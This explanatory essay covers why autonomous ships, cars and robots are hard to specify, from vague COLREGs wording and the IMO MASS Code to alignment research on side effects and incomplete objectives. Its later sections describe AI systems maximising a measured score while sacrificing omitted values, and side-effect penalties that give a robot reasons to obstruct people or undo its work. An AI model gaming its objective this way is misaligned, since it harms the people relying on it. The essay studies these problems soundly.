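Under the first part of Rule 2, obeying the other rules does not excuse a crew that neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. The second part requires the crew to allow for dangers that may make it necessary to depart from the rules. A navigator therefore has to know when to depart from them, but the COLREGs do not define the ordinary practice of seamen or give a distance at which the exception begins.

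Engineers can test whether a ship follows a rule, but to test whether it breaks the rule at the right moment, they would have to define the danger and the permitted manoeuvres. Those definitions would turn the exception into another rule, which would have its own exceptions.

The rules for routine encounters are vague too. When two power-driven ships are crossing and might collide, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way. The other must "stand on", or hold its course and speed. A computer can work out which ship should give way from their positions and courses, but a programmer has to supply several other quantities.

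| Rule | Wording | What the programmer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Act "in ample time" | A distance or a number of minutes |
| 8 | Pass at a "safe distance" | A distance |
| 16 | Take "early and substantial action" | When to act, and how far to turn or slow down |
| 17 | The ship standing on may act "as soon as it becomes apparent" that the other is not giving way | How long to wait |
| 19 | Proceed at a "safe speed" in restricted visibility | A speed, and how poor the visibility must be |

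Rules of thumb exist for some of these. Porathe quotes advice from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, to pass at least two nautical miles from other ships in the open sea and one mile in restricted waters. But he shows a chart of the traffic off Skagen, at the northern tip of Denmark, where giving way to one ship could put a vessel in the path of another, starting an unpredictable chain of conflicts. The Sound between Helsingør in Denmark and Helsingborg in Sweden is only about two nautical miles wide and ferries cross it all day, so ships there cannot keep to the open-sea distance.

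Some of what seafarers do is not in the rules. Miyoshi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Rules Required for Operating Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, point out that the COLREGs have no provisions for an encounter among three ships. The COLREGs also have no rule that a moving ship must keep clear of one at anchor, though seafarers treat keeping clear as good seamanship. Crews also quite often agree by radio to pass on the opposite side from the one the rules prescribe.

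Even the definition of visibility depends on people. Ships are "in sight of one another" only when one can see the other by eye. If fog prevents this, Rule 19 applies, which means that neither ship has the right to stand on and both have to avoid a collision. An autonomous ship with infrared cameras might detect another ship in a fog bank even though that ship's crew cannot see it. To know which rules apply, the autonomous ship has to estimate what a person could see. Porathe suggests that it could compare its radar with its ordinary camera images, because a ship that appears only on radar is probably hidden from human eyes.

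### Whether to put numbers in the rules

Porathe argues against rewriting the COLREGs in miles, degrees and minutes. The text would become very long and still miss some situations, and its figures would go out of date as ships and training changed. He would keep the rules general and make the software precise. Large ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Programmers could use records of these broadcasts to measure how much space navigators keep around their ships in a particular area, and count a manoeuvre as "early" if the ship makes it before another vessel enters that space.

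This would give programmers usable numbers, with different ones for Skagen and the open Atlantic. But the records show what navigators did, including those who turned late and were lucky. Local habits can also conflict with the rules. An officer on a fast ferry between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn told Porathe that his ship kept out of the way of "everything that moves", although the rules would sometimes have required it to stand on. Software that learned from this ferry would fit local practice but break the written rules.

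Vague wording has advantages over numerical limits. It can cover a type of ship that nobody had imagined in 1972. After a collision, a court can consider what each crew knew and decide whether they acted early enough, and Porathe notes that the court can distinguish negligence from gross negligence. A fixed distance might protect a captain who kept to it on a night when any sensible sailor would have turned sooner. Not knowing the exact limit also gives a captain a reason to stay well clear of it.

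This works only if people understand the words in much the same way. Captains have similar training, know that a collision could kill them, and may have to explain themselves in court. Even so, they sometimes misread one another. In 1972 the pilot of the bulk carrier *Adarte* assumed that the ferry *St. Germain* would cross ahead of him in the English Channel, but her captain was turning to run along the outside of the traffic lanes. The pilot made a series of small turns to give way, when the rules called for a substantial one, and the ships collided. The ferry sank and some of her passengers died.

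With software, someone has to decide what "early" means before the ship sails. A programmer who chooses six miles has interpreted the law, and a court may disagree after an accident. By then every ship running that software will have been making the same mistake, whereas a captain's misreading affects one ship at a time. But the company can correct its whole fleet with an update, which is much easier than correcting every captain's reading of the rule.

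### The Kobe survey

Between November 2020 and February 2021, Miyoshi and colleagues at Kobe University asked 130 pilots, captains and navigation officers whether "in ample time" needs a numerical standard. 57 said yes and 73 said no. Those in favour suggested figures including 6, 8 and 12 miles, while some said they couldn't name one because it depended on how crowded the sea was. If two ships are on course to collide at right angles, each doing 15 knots, acting at 6 miles leaves them about 17 minutes and acting at 12 miles leaves 34.

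Nearly three-quarters of the respondents (96) thought that autonomous ships should have to show seamanship. They were much more evenly divided on whether such a ship should be allowed to disregard the rules in a critical situation, with 69 in favour and 61 against. These answers are somewhat inconsistent, since knowing when to break a rule is part of seamanship. Only 63 respondents recognised the freedom to break the rules in such a situation as a principle of the COLREGs. This surprised the researchers, because the principle is essentially the second part of Rule 2.

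The survey records opinions rather than behaviour, and 90 of the 130 respondents were Japanese. Few respondents can have had much experience of autonomous ships at the time. But Rule 2 refers to these people's ordinary practice, and they disagree about whether part of it could be given to a programmer as a number.

### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, has kept the vague wording. After nearly a decade of discussion, its safety committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in May, and it took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. Under the code, autonomous ships should comply with the COLREGs and have no privileges over conventional ships. Their decisions to change course or speed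 should be "timely", and avoiding one collision should not create another "intolerable risk". The navigation chapter gives no distances for these manoeuvres, and the code defines an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable.

For autonomous ships, the IMO still relies largely on a human seafarer. A master is responsible for the ship at all times, though the master may be ashore in a remote operations centre. Remote operators need at least the qualifications that international rules require of seafarers. This keeps someone in charge who knows the ordinary practice of seamen, but the navigation system may decide when to turn. The master must be able to override it, which helps only if the master notices a bad decision in time.

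Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, analyzes a late draft of the code and sees a contradiction between defining functions as autonomous and requiring human oversight of them. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), based on another draft, reported in May that there was no specific standard for interpreting sounds or radio calls. Most autonomous navigation systems could not interpret these at the time, so they could not have taken part when crews agreed by radio to depart from the rules.

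These matters may change before the code becomes binding. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the organisation expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and for it to take effect on 1 January 2032. Governments will first report on how the voluntary code works in practice, and the Maritime Safety Committee planned to start designing this trial phase in December 2026. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* records a view that meeting the 2030 target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

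### What a driving test shows

People who write traffic rules can rely on competent readers partly because drivers and ships' officers need licences. A driverless car would need approval as both a vehicle and a driver. London and Danks (2018) point out in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* that the two approvals are granted on different grounds.

Regulators check vehicles against performance standards. A brake standard, for instance, can specify how quickly a car must stop from a given speed on a given surface. This works because the conditions are known. For some parts, such as those inside the engine, the rest of the vehicle determines the conditions. For others, the driver makes sure the conditions are suitable. A manufacturer can show that cruise control holds a steady 70 mph, but the driver decides whether 70 mph is sensible in fog. Even cruise control that adjusts its own speed depends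 on a driver to judge when to use it.

A driverless car has to recognise for itself what kind of situation it is in and choose suitable behaviour. Outside a restricted setting, nobody can list all the situations in advance, so regulators cannot write a tolerance for each one. London and Danks doubt that performance standards for recognising situations are possible.

The driving test doesn't list the situations either. DVSA's *Car driving test* sets a total time of between 38 and 40 minutes. That is a tiny sample of someone's driving. A driver who made one dangerous mistake an hour on average, at random, would have about a 51% chance (e^(−2/3)) of making none in 40 minutes. An examiner who knew nothing else about the candidate would have little reason to let him drive alone.

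A driving examiner knows that the candidate is a person. London and Danks observe that the licensing system treats knowledge of the rules and success on a simple course as sufficient evidence of the abilities a driver will need anywhere. In the eyesight check, for example, the candidate has to read a number plate from 20 metres. A person who can do this can almost certainly also recognise a child half hidden behind a parked van, and knows that the child may run out. A camera with software for reading number plates could pass the same check without being able to recognise children.

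The driving test is far from perfect even for people, and new drivers crash more often than experienced ones. It works as well as it does because authorities have a century of experience with human drivers who passed similar tests, and because people who have one of the abilities needed for driving tend to have the others. A driving system may combine excellent reactions with a weakness that no person has, and an update may change its weaknesses. A longer test would help less than one might expect. London and Danks consider a claim such as two million miles without an accident relatively uninformative unless the company also describes the conditions in which the car drove those miles.

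Officers at sea take on wider responsibilities as they gain experience. Porathe mentions that one could defend an AI that keeps learning on the bridge by comparing it to a licensed third mate rising through the ranks, though he thinks IMO is unlikely to accept an AI without certified, predictable behaviour. The comparison assumes that the AI, like the mate, will apply what it has learned sensibly in new situations. In the Kobe survey, 36 of the 61 seafarers who would not let an autonomous ship disregard the rules in a critical situation doubted this, saying that such ships can respond only to situations they have already experienced.

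## The case that a complete specification cannot be written

Many engineers argue that nobody can write a complete specification for a robot that works among people in a street, hospital or harbour, however long they spend on it. The seafarers who doubted that autonomous ships could handle unfamiliar situations were applying the same argument to ships.

### The semantic gap and its causes

*Mind the Gaps* (2019), by Burton, Habli and colleagues at Bosch, the University of York and a hospital in Bradford, sets out the argument in detail. It describes a semantic gap between a system's specification and people's intentions for the system, which cover more and are partly unspoken and ambiguous.

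Burton and colleagues give three causes. One is an *open context*, an environment too varied and changeable to describe completely at design time. A city street contains people and vehicles of many shapes and speeds, and it will change as new kinds of vehicle appear and people get used to driverless cars. A specification that was complete when approved would therefore go out of date.

Another cause is the complexity of the system itself. A driverless car combines several kinds of sensor, because each has its own weaknesses, and its software has to predict what other road users intend. Its designers may be unable to tell what it will decide in a given situation.

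The remaining cause is the transfer of decisions from people to the machine, including the ethical judgements that a driver sometimes has to make. Redfield (2019), in *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*, gives the example of a robot picking up a cup. Engineers can test whether the robot can pick up a cup and which cup it picks up. They also have to ask whether it should pick up a cup at all. The robot may get this wrong because its designers never understood what it needed to do.

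*Safe AI* (2022) restates these causes and describes human intuition and ethical judgement as "non-specifiable". People disagree about whether anyone could specify them, so describing them this way assumes the conclusion.

Burton and colleagues conclude that a complete specification of the environment is impossible for automated driving in cities. They are probably right, but Zave and Jackson's test does not require one, because K has to contain only the facts on which the requirement depends. The lift's K left out nearly everything about the building, and the argument still worked. An argument that a specification cannot be complete in this sense has to show that engineers can't find all the facts that matter, or can't say what the machine should do about them.

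People who call this task "intractable" may mean that nobody can put the knowledge into words, that the list of exceptions is endless, that there are too many combinations of conditions, or that people disagree about the right behaviour. These claims need different evidence, and some are much more convincing than others.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

People expect a human decision-maker to do something "reasonable". In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), Leahy, Asgari and other members of an IEEE working group observe that what is reasonable in a given situation may be obvious to people but very difficult to turn into requirements.

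The difficulty arises even with housework. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020), in *Autonomics*, imagine an employer who wants to automate floor cleaning completely. The specification could describe where and how to sweep, which kinds of dirt to remove, or how the floor should look afterwards. That would still leave open whether the robot may unplug a device in its way and how much risk of breaking something is acceptable. Harel and colleagues also ask whether a valet-parking robot would notice a child left in the car or a dog underneath it, and what the robot would do next.

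This difficulty is real but smaller than it looks. As with the hospital porter's omissions, anyone can write a rule about the child or the dog once somebody has mentioned them. On Collins's account, collective knowledge is the only kind that people cannot make explicit for the foreseeable future. People can also judge behaviour they could not have described beforehand, as driving examiners do, so engineers can show them a simulation and ask what looks wrong.

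Harel and colleagues give an example of a requirement that might emerge in this way. An automated golf cart may repeat a path so precisely that it wears a track in the grass, and its designers might respond by making it vary its route. Interviewing golfers would not have revealed this problem, because no human driver is precise enough to cause it. A specification can therefore be incomplete even if it includes everything human drivers know.

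### Exceptions without end

The computer scientist John McCarthy wanted to give programs common sense in the form of logical sentences, and soon ran into what he called the "qualification problem". His 1980 paper *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions to the rule for using the boat until it is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

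McCarthy develops the point with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to an "inventive dunce", who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. If bridges are ruled out, the dunce proposes a helicopter. When told the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle as stated doesn't exclude any of these possibilities.

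You could silence him by adding that nothing can go wrong with the boat, but McCarthy calls this cheating. An engineer could cheat in the same way by adding "Nothing else prevents a safe delivery" to K for the robot on ward 4. R would then follow from K and S, and the specification would pass the formal test for completeness. But K would contain a statement that nobody can check and that will sometimes be false.

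McCarthy's own answer is a form of reasoning that he called circumscription. Let prevents(x) mean that x prevents the delivery. The robot starts with a general rule:

If there is no x such that prevents(x), the delivery succeeds.

Circumscription adds the assumption that nothing prevents the delivery unless the known facts imply that it does. If the facts imply no obstacle, the robot concludes that there is none and sets off. If a nurse then reports that a fire door is locked, the robot withdraws that conclusion. It could not do so in ordinary logic, because anything that follows from K and S still follows after someone adds a fact to K.

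Circumscription lets a robot act, much as people do, without first ruling out every unlikely obstacle. But it does not assure a certifier that the known facts include everything relevant. McCarthy recognised this limit, noting that circumscription can be treated as a rule of inference in a puzzle but is "a rule of conjecture" in real life.

An endless list of exceptions would not matter much if all the missing ones were very unlikely, because engineers rarely need R to hold with certainty. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement for less than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. A K that omitted only very rare exceptions might be good enough for that requirement.

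The problem is to show that the omitted exceptions are rare. McCarthy points out that people solving the puzzle do not estimate the probability of a bridge, because the bridge never occurs to them. Engineers likewise do not estimate the probability of an exception they have not thought of. They can learn how often surprises occur by putting the system into use, but Leahy and colleagues note that this would mean running an unverified system for a long time to gather the data. The qualification problem shows that nobody can prove the list is complete, but how much the missing exceptions matter is a separate, empirical question.

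### Too many combinations

*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists what the makers of a driverless car should check. Its four headings are the operational design domain, the objects and events the car must detect and respond to, the car's manoeuvres, and its handling of faults. The American road safety agency had described operational design domains with a short list that ended in "other domain constraints". Koopman and Fratrik had found from their work on various vehicles that "other" covered a great deal. Their list of objects includes funeral processions, street dining, endangered species and low-flying aircraft, and their list of events includes people using chairs to reserve parking spaces.

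The makers generally have to show that the car handles each combination of items from the four headings properly, or declare that combination outside the car's intended domain. Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, because in a large fleet unlikely events often happen to some vehicle.

The number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of conditions considered. If a company considers only ten conditions, such as the weather, the light and the road surface, and allows five values for each, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible situations. Testing each one for a minute, without a break, would take more than 18 years. Adding an eleventh condition would increase that to about 93 years.

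Pairwise testing requires far fewer tests. Testers choose them so that every value of each condition occurs at least once with every value of each other condition. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, and 50 well-chosen tests can cover them all. The method relies on most failures depending on only one or two conditions, and it can miss a failure that depends on three.

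Suppose that nobody listed funeral processions in a driverless car's specification. In many American states, cars in a procession may follow the lead car through a red light, so a driverless car with a green light needs to let them pass.

| Test plan | Tests | Combinations of two values covered | Combinations of three values covered | Tests with a funeral procession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every situation | 9,765,625 | 1,125 of 1,125 | 15,000 of 15,000 | 0 |
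| Pairwise | 50 | 1,125 of 1,125 | at most 6,000 of 15,000 | 0 |

The 18-year test plan is no better than the 50-minute one at finding this problem, because none of its tests includes a procession. Testers can vary only what somebody has thought of. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that the formal descriptions of operating domains proposed in recent standards are based on human understanding of what may vary. Koopman and Fratrik call their own long list "almost certainly incomplete", and they end an excerpt published on a blog by asking readers whether they have missed anything.

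A huge number of situations alone does not make a specification impossible to write, because one rule can cover millions of them. "Never drive too fast to stop within the distance you can see to be clear" applies in nearly all of the 9,765,625 situations. Chess has far more positions, yet its rules fit on a few pages. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, compares a chess robot with a driverless car and notes that the rules of chess are static and well understood, while traffic rules are dynamic and hard to formalise.

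The number of combinations is therefore mainly an obstacle to testing. It becomes an obstacle to writing the specification when many combinations need their own rules. Koopman and Fratrik think some will, because factors that a car handles well separately may be dangerous together. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, see a similar problem with traditional methods, which require engineers to identify each type of hazard and design a mechanism to detect and contain it. They consider this approach generally unworkable in an unpredictable environment, and one list they cite for autonomous vehicles already has 176 hazards. They suggest supplementing it with a trusted monitor that watches the running system and hands control to a simpler backup when it detects a violation of an essential property. The monitor wouldn't need a list of causes, but somebody would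 still have to specify the essential properties.

### Disagreement about the right behaviour

Harel and colleagues imagine an automated delivery vehicle at a chemical plant. The plant's owner may want the vehicle to drive carefully through a stop sign when a delivery is very urgent, but the manufacturer may have programmed it to obey every sign to limit its own liability. Both know what they want and could easily write it down, but one specification can't satisfy both.

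Burton and colleagues describe a similar conflict on public roads. A driver may cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle and keep traffic moving. A car that never crossed the line would stop where other drivers did not expect it to, and one might hit it from behind.

Someone with enough authority can settle such questions. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues reported that German law did not allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation, on the grounds that nobody should endanger one person to save another. Many people would probably decide differently, but a specification can be complete even if they dislike it, and this rule would have given a programmer a clear answer.

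Most of these questions did not have to be settled in advance for human drivers, because each driver decided on the spot and the courts considered the few cases that went badly wrong. A specification has to contain the answers beforehand. Harel and colleagues doubt that the people concerned can prescribe what a system should do in every case that involves major human and business risks. Their doubt is most convincing for situations that nobody has imagined, because no authority can rule on those. Disagreement about the right action then matters less than the specification's failure to include the situation at all.

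### Why learning moves the problem

A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to list the exceptions, and this may seem to solve the specification problem. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats learning from examples as an advantage because it makes neural networks suitable for problems that people can't specify in detail.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses the example of an automated braking system in which a learned detector decides whether there is a pedestrian and a conventional controller brakes when one is within a set distance. Engineers can specify the controller exactly and check its program against the specification. To do the same for the detector, they would have to define a pedestrian in a way that includes a wheelchair user, a child dressed as a ghost and a man crouching to tie his shoelace, but excludes a cardboard figure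 outside a shop. Instead, they train the detector on many pictures that people have labelled. The labellers use their tacit knowledge of what counts as a pedestrian and never have to state it.

A certifier still needs to know whether the detector has learned what the labellers meant. The specification requires the controller to brake for any pedestrian the detector reports, so for the car to be safe, K must include the statement that the detector reports every pedestrian in time. Nobody can confirm that statement by reading the network's millions of numerical weights, and tests cover only the kinds of scene that somebody collected or simulated. Burton and colleagues describe this as turning the problem of deriving a specification into the problem of demonstrating that the learned behaviour meets the intent, but the intent itself remains unstated.

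They illustrate this with two consecutive video frames that look the same to a person. A network might give an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian in the first frame, but only 26% in the next, with a 67% probability that it is a road sign. If the controller brakes whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 50%, it will start braking and then release the brakes. Engineers can reduce this problem by combining several frames, but first someone has to notice that the system lacks the common-sense knowledge that a pedestrian does not turn into a road sign in a thirtieth of a second.

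The percentages are an illustration from 2019 and do not show how often current detectors make such mistakes. Burton and colleagues acknowledged even then that trained networks could classify objects more accurately than people. A better detector reduces the risk, but the certifier still needs evidence about the situations in which it makes mistakes. A detector with an excellent average might do badly with wheelchair users at dusk. Testers would have to think of testing that group separately to find this, because the average would not show it.

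Sifakis and Harel propose "relative verification" as a partial solution. Engineers would prove that the conventional parts of a system are correct, assuming that the learned parts are. They would then have to define "correct" for the learned parts, and Sifakis and Harel expect a probabilistic definition. This approach is useful because it separates what engineers can prove from what they have to estimate, but the estimate still depends on having the right test cases.

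Regulators have begun to ask for evidence about learning. Rabe (2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has listed 72 objectives for approving systems based on machine learning. He finds that ISO 21448, the car standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, still does not explicitly support managing the data a system learns from. For a learned detector, those data determine much of what a written definition would otherwise specify.

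### The reply that no specification was ever complete

Defenders of ordinary engineering can reply that nobody has ever specified a complex system completely, and that people fly in such systems every day. Burton and colleagues accept that making a specification match people's intentions is already a general problem for complex systems, but they think autonomy makes it far more difficult. The V-model, a traditional development process that ISO 26262 relies on, assumes that engineers know all the requirements at the start. Sifakis and Harel consider this unrealistic even for complex systems with no autonomy, because companies often build these by modifying older ones.

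The same complaint is common in software unrelated to robots. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes a "requirement gap" between what people want and what they have stated, and a "model gap" between the assumed environment and the real one. The requirement gap may arise because people left something out, wrote it ambiguously, asked for conflicting things or changed their minds. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the two gaps are faults in R and K respectively.

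This reply is right about the history. It also refutes the simplest version of the argument, that an incomplete specification is enough reason to refuse approval, because by that standard nobody could have approved an airliner. Incomplete specifications are still useful. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) points out that without a specification it is difficult or impossible to judge whether a system is working as intended.

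But in many older systems, a person dealt with whatever the specification omitted. A doctor still does this in Burton and colleagues' other case study, a program called AI Clinician, which advises on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program sorts patients into 750 states according to 48 recorded variables, and recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. It does not take into account the patient's history or anything that is not in the electronic record, so it might recommend more fluid when any doctor at the bedside could tell that the patient already has too much. The doctor can then ignore the advice. This serious omission from the specification does not harm the patient as long as the doctor is paying attention and does not rely on the program too much.

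A driverless car has no "backup driver" to do this, so Burton and colleagues infer that its specification has to cover what the car should do in all situations, including those where it can't reach a completely safe state.

Some machines have long worked without anyone to catch their mistakes. An airbag inflates before the driver can react, nobody supervises a pacemaker from minute to minute, and passengers now operate lifts without an attendant. But these machines have narrow jobs, and engineers control much of what can happen around them. A lift, for example, runs in a closed shaft behind doors that stay locked until it arrives. The new difficulty comes from removing human supervision from machines that work in an open context.

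Engineers can add each missing case when they discover it. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this as the usual practice with automated vehicles, whose developers close known gaps by adding functions or operating modes. Each addition makes the vehicle more complex, and the developers still have no general way to handle the next gap.

Engineers also have to find out that a gap in the specification exists. Harel and colleagues observe that it is not even clear how to write a formal "trouble ticket" for behaviour that a person noticed but the original specification did not mention. Human workers report such things informally. A porter who finds that ward 4 has moved will mention it when he gets back to the pharmacy. A robot that delivers to the ward's old location may record a success, and its engineers will learn of the omission only when a nurse phones to ask where the medicine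 is.

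## What happens to values an objective leaves out

A robot that takes medicine to a ward's old location lacks information its engineers never gave it. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about a worse kind of failure. Many AI systems look for the behaviour that scores highest on an objective, a numerical measure of success. If the objective omits something people value, such a system may sacrifice it for a slightly higher score.

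Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, which they call a negative side effect. The designers could penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but it might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such exception. The designers want the robot to move the box "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but they can't write those constraints down.

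### Speed and care

Suppose a delivery robot has ten units of effort to divide between speed, s, and care, c. The true value of its work is √(s × c), so speed is worthless without care. The engineers can measure speed with a clock but have no measure of care, so they reward speed alone.

| Speed | Care | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
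| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the robot starts out slow and careful, rewarding speed improves its work at first. Once its effort is split evenly between speed and care, every further gain in the score makes the work worse. At full speed the score is twice what it was at the even split, and the true value of the work is zero. The engineers see only the score, which keeps rising. The robot drops care only because care uses up effort that could go into speed.

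A robot that is bad at optimising might get stuck at a speed of 8, where it would still deliver most of the value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves something similar about far more capable systems given a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable system tends to cause a catastrophe. Preventing this through a better objective would take an impractical amount of information. Limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something useful.

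### The theorem on omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes, all of which people value. The robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

They first prove that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute the objective omits is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise its score, so the state would not be final. This is why care falls to zero in the example.

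Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the lowest possible level is intolerable. First, for any level of true value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact. Loosely, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the true value below u, however low u is. If the compactness condition fails, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete objective.

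A real robot may escape the theorem in several ways:

- The theorem assumes that a higher level of a mentioned attribute always earns a higher score. The robot for ward 4 has to deliver within thirty minutes, and its engineers need not reward it for arriving in five.
- The robot has to keep optimising until it approaches the best possible score. Many robots have neither the time nor the ability.
- The omitted attribute has to be able to fall a long way. A light, slow, padded robot can do only so much damage to a corridor.
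- The objective has to stay fixed, whereas engineers usually change it when people complain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this last option. At a speed of 2 and care of 8, an extra unit of speed would add about 0.9 to the true value and an extra unit of care only about 0.24, so it makes sense to reward speed. At the even split, an extra unit of either would add the same amount, and the engineers should stop rewarding speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated corrections of this kind can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and does not obstruct them. But the engineers have to know how much care matters at each point, which they can't if nobody has noticed that the objective omits it.

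### Incomplete contracts

Employers have a similar problem with people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that contracts also omit most of what could happen. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Contracts have these gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't enforce a term that depends on something nobody can verify.

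Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room and does not mention the vase in her path. She walks around the vase anyway. A court or an employer would find an implied term in the contract against breaking things. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. Courts, custom and shared norms supply the terms the contract leaves out, and both parties rely on this when they sign it. The hospital relied on it too when it gave its porter a one-line instruction.

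Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will give robots access to this structure. A robot would have to predict which actions the community would condemn and count them as losses. They don't recommend programming in a fixed set of norms, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, breaking the vase doesn't matter, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

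This is more a research programme than a method, although language and vision models have since become a possible source of such norms. The comparison is also limited because a worker has interests of her own, which an employer can threaten or reward. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), an AI system has no inherent values, and its goals conflict with people's because nobody can specify an objective completely. Shame and unemployment therefore have no effect on a robot unless its designers build in some equivalent.

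Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a finding from economics that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, which are easy to measure but encourage teaching to the test. They suggest that a driverless car might also need a weaker reward for speed, because cooperation with other drivers is hard to measure. In the speed and care example, however, halving the reward for speed would not change the robot's behavior, because full speed would still score highest. A teacher on a fixed salary has other reasons to teach well, but the robot would take care only if its objective included some reward for care, even a rough one.

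### Penalties for changing the environment

Another remedy is to discourage the robot from changing things unnecessarily. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and β sets how much that matters. With a suitable β, the robot walks around the vase, because breaking it would save only a moment, but still breaks eggs when someone wants an omelette.

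Choosing a baseline for measuring a robot's side effects is difficult. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one simulated test, a robot in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot done nothing from the start, the robot may undo its own good work. For example, it earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt, then puts it back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the later effects of each action with those of doing nothing at that moment.

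Side-effect penalties also need a good measure of change, d. If d only records whether the robot can restore the baseline, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead measures how many possible states of the world the robot has made harder to reach. *Attainable utility preservation* adds up how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve each of a set of other goals it might have had. Both measures passed all the tests when used with the step-by-step baseline, but the tests took place in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares.

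*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three weaknesses of the original attainable-utility method. The designers have to compute the best possible performance on every extra goal, and they have no principled way to choose the strength of the penalty. The third weakness, which matters most to a certifier, is that they get no guarantee about how often the robot will do harm.

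The penalty may also protect the wrong things. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. A hospital robot that holds a lift for ten minutes keeps all its options open, while a patient on a trolley has to wait. Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box, and a driverless car that stops on a motorway poses the same problem.

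### Inferring preferences from a room

A penalty for change applies equally to all changes until someone specifies which ones matter. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) try to infer which changes matter from the state of the room. For example, if a vase is still intact after people have lived with it for years, they have probably taken care not to break it.

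One algorithm considers different preferences that a room's previous occupant, Alice, might have had. For each, it works out how likely she would have been to leave the room as the robot finds it. It then picks the preferences that best explain the room's state and adds them to the robot's stated objective.

Suppose Alice would break the vase on half her trips across the room if she didn't care about it, and never if she did. After one trip, an intact vase is twice as likely if she cares. After ten trips, it is 1,024 times as likely. But if the vase stands in a corner she never passes, it would be intact either way, so the robot can't learn from it whether she cares.

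In one gridworld experiment, a toy train needed batteries, which the stated objective didn't mention. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, whereas the impact penalties discouraged the robot from using a battery. But when the vase was far from Alice's route, the robot walked straight through it, which the penalties would have prevented. The robot avoided the vase when the researchers left Alice's starting point uncertain, because she might then have had a chance to break it.

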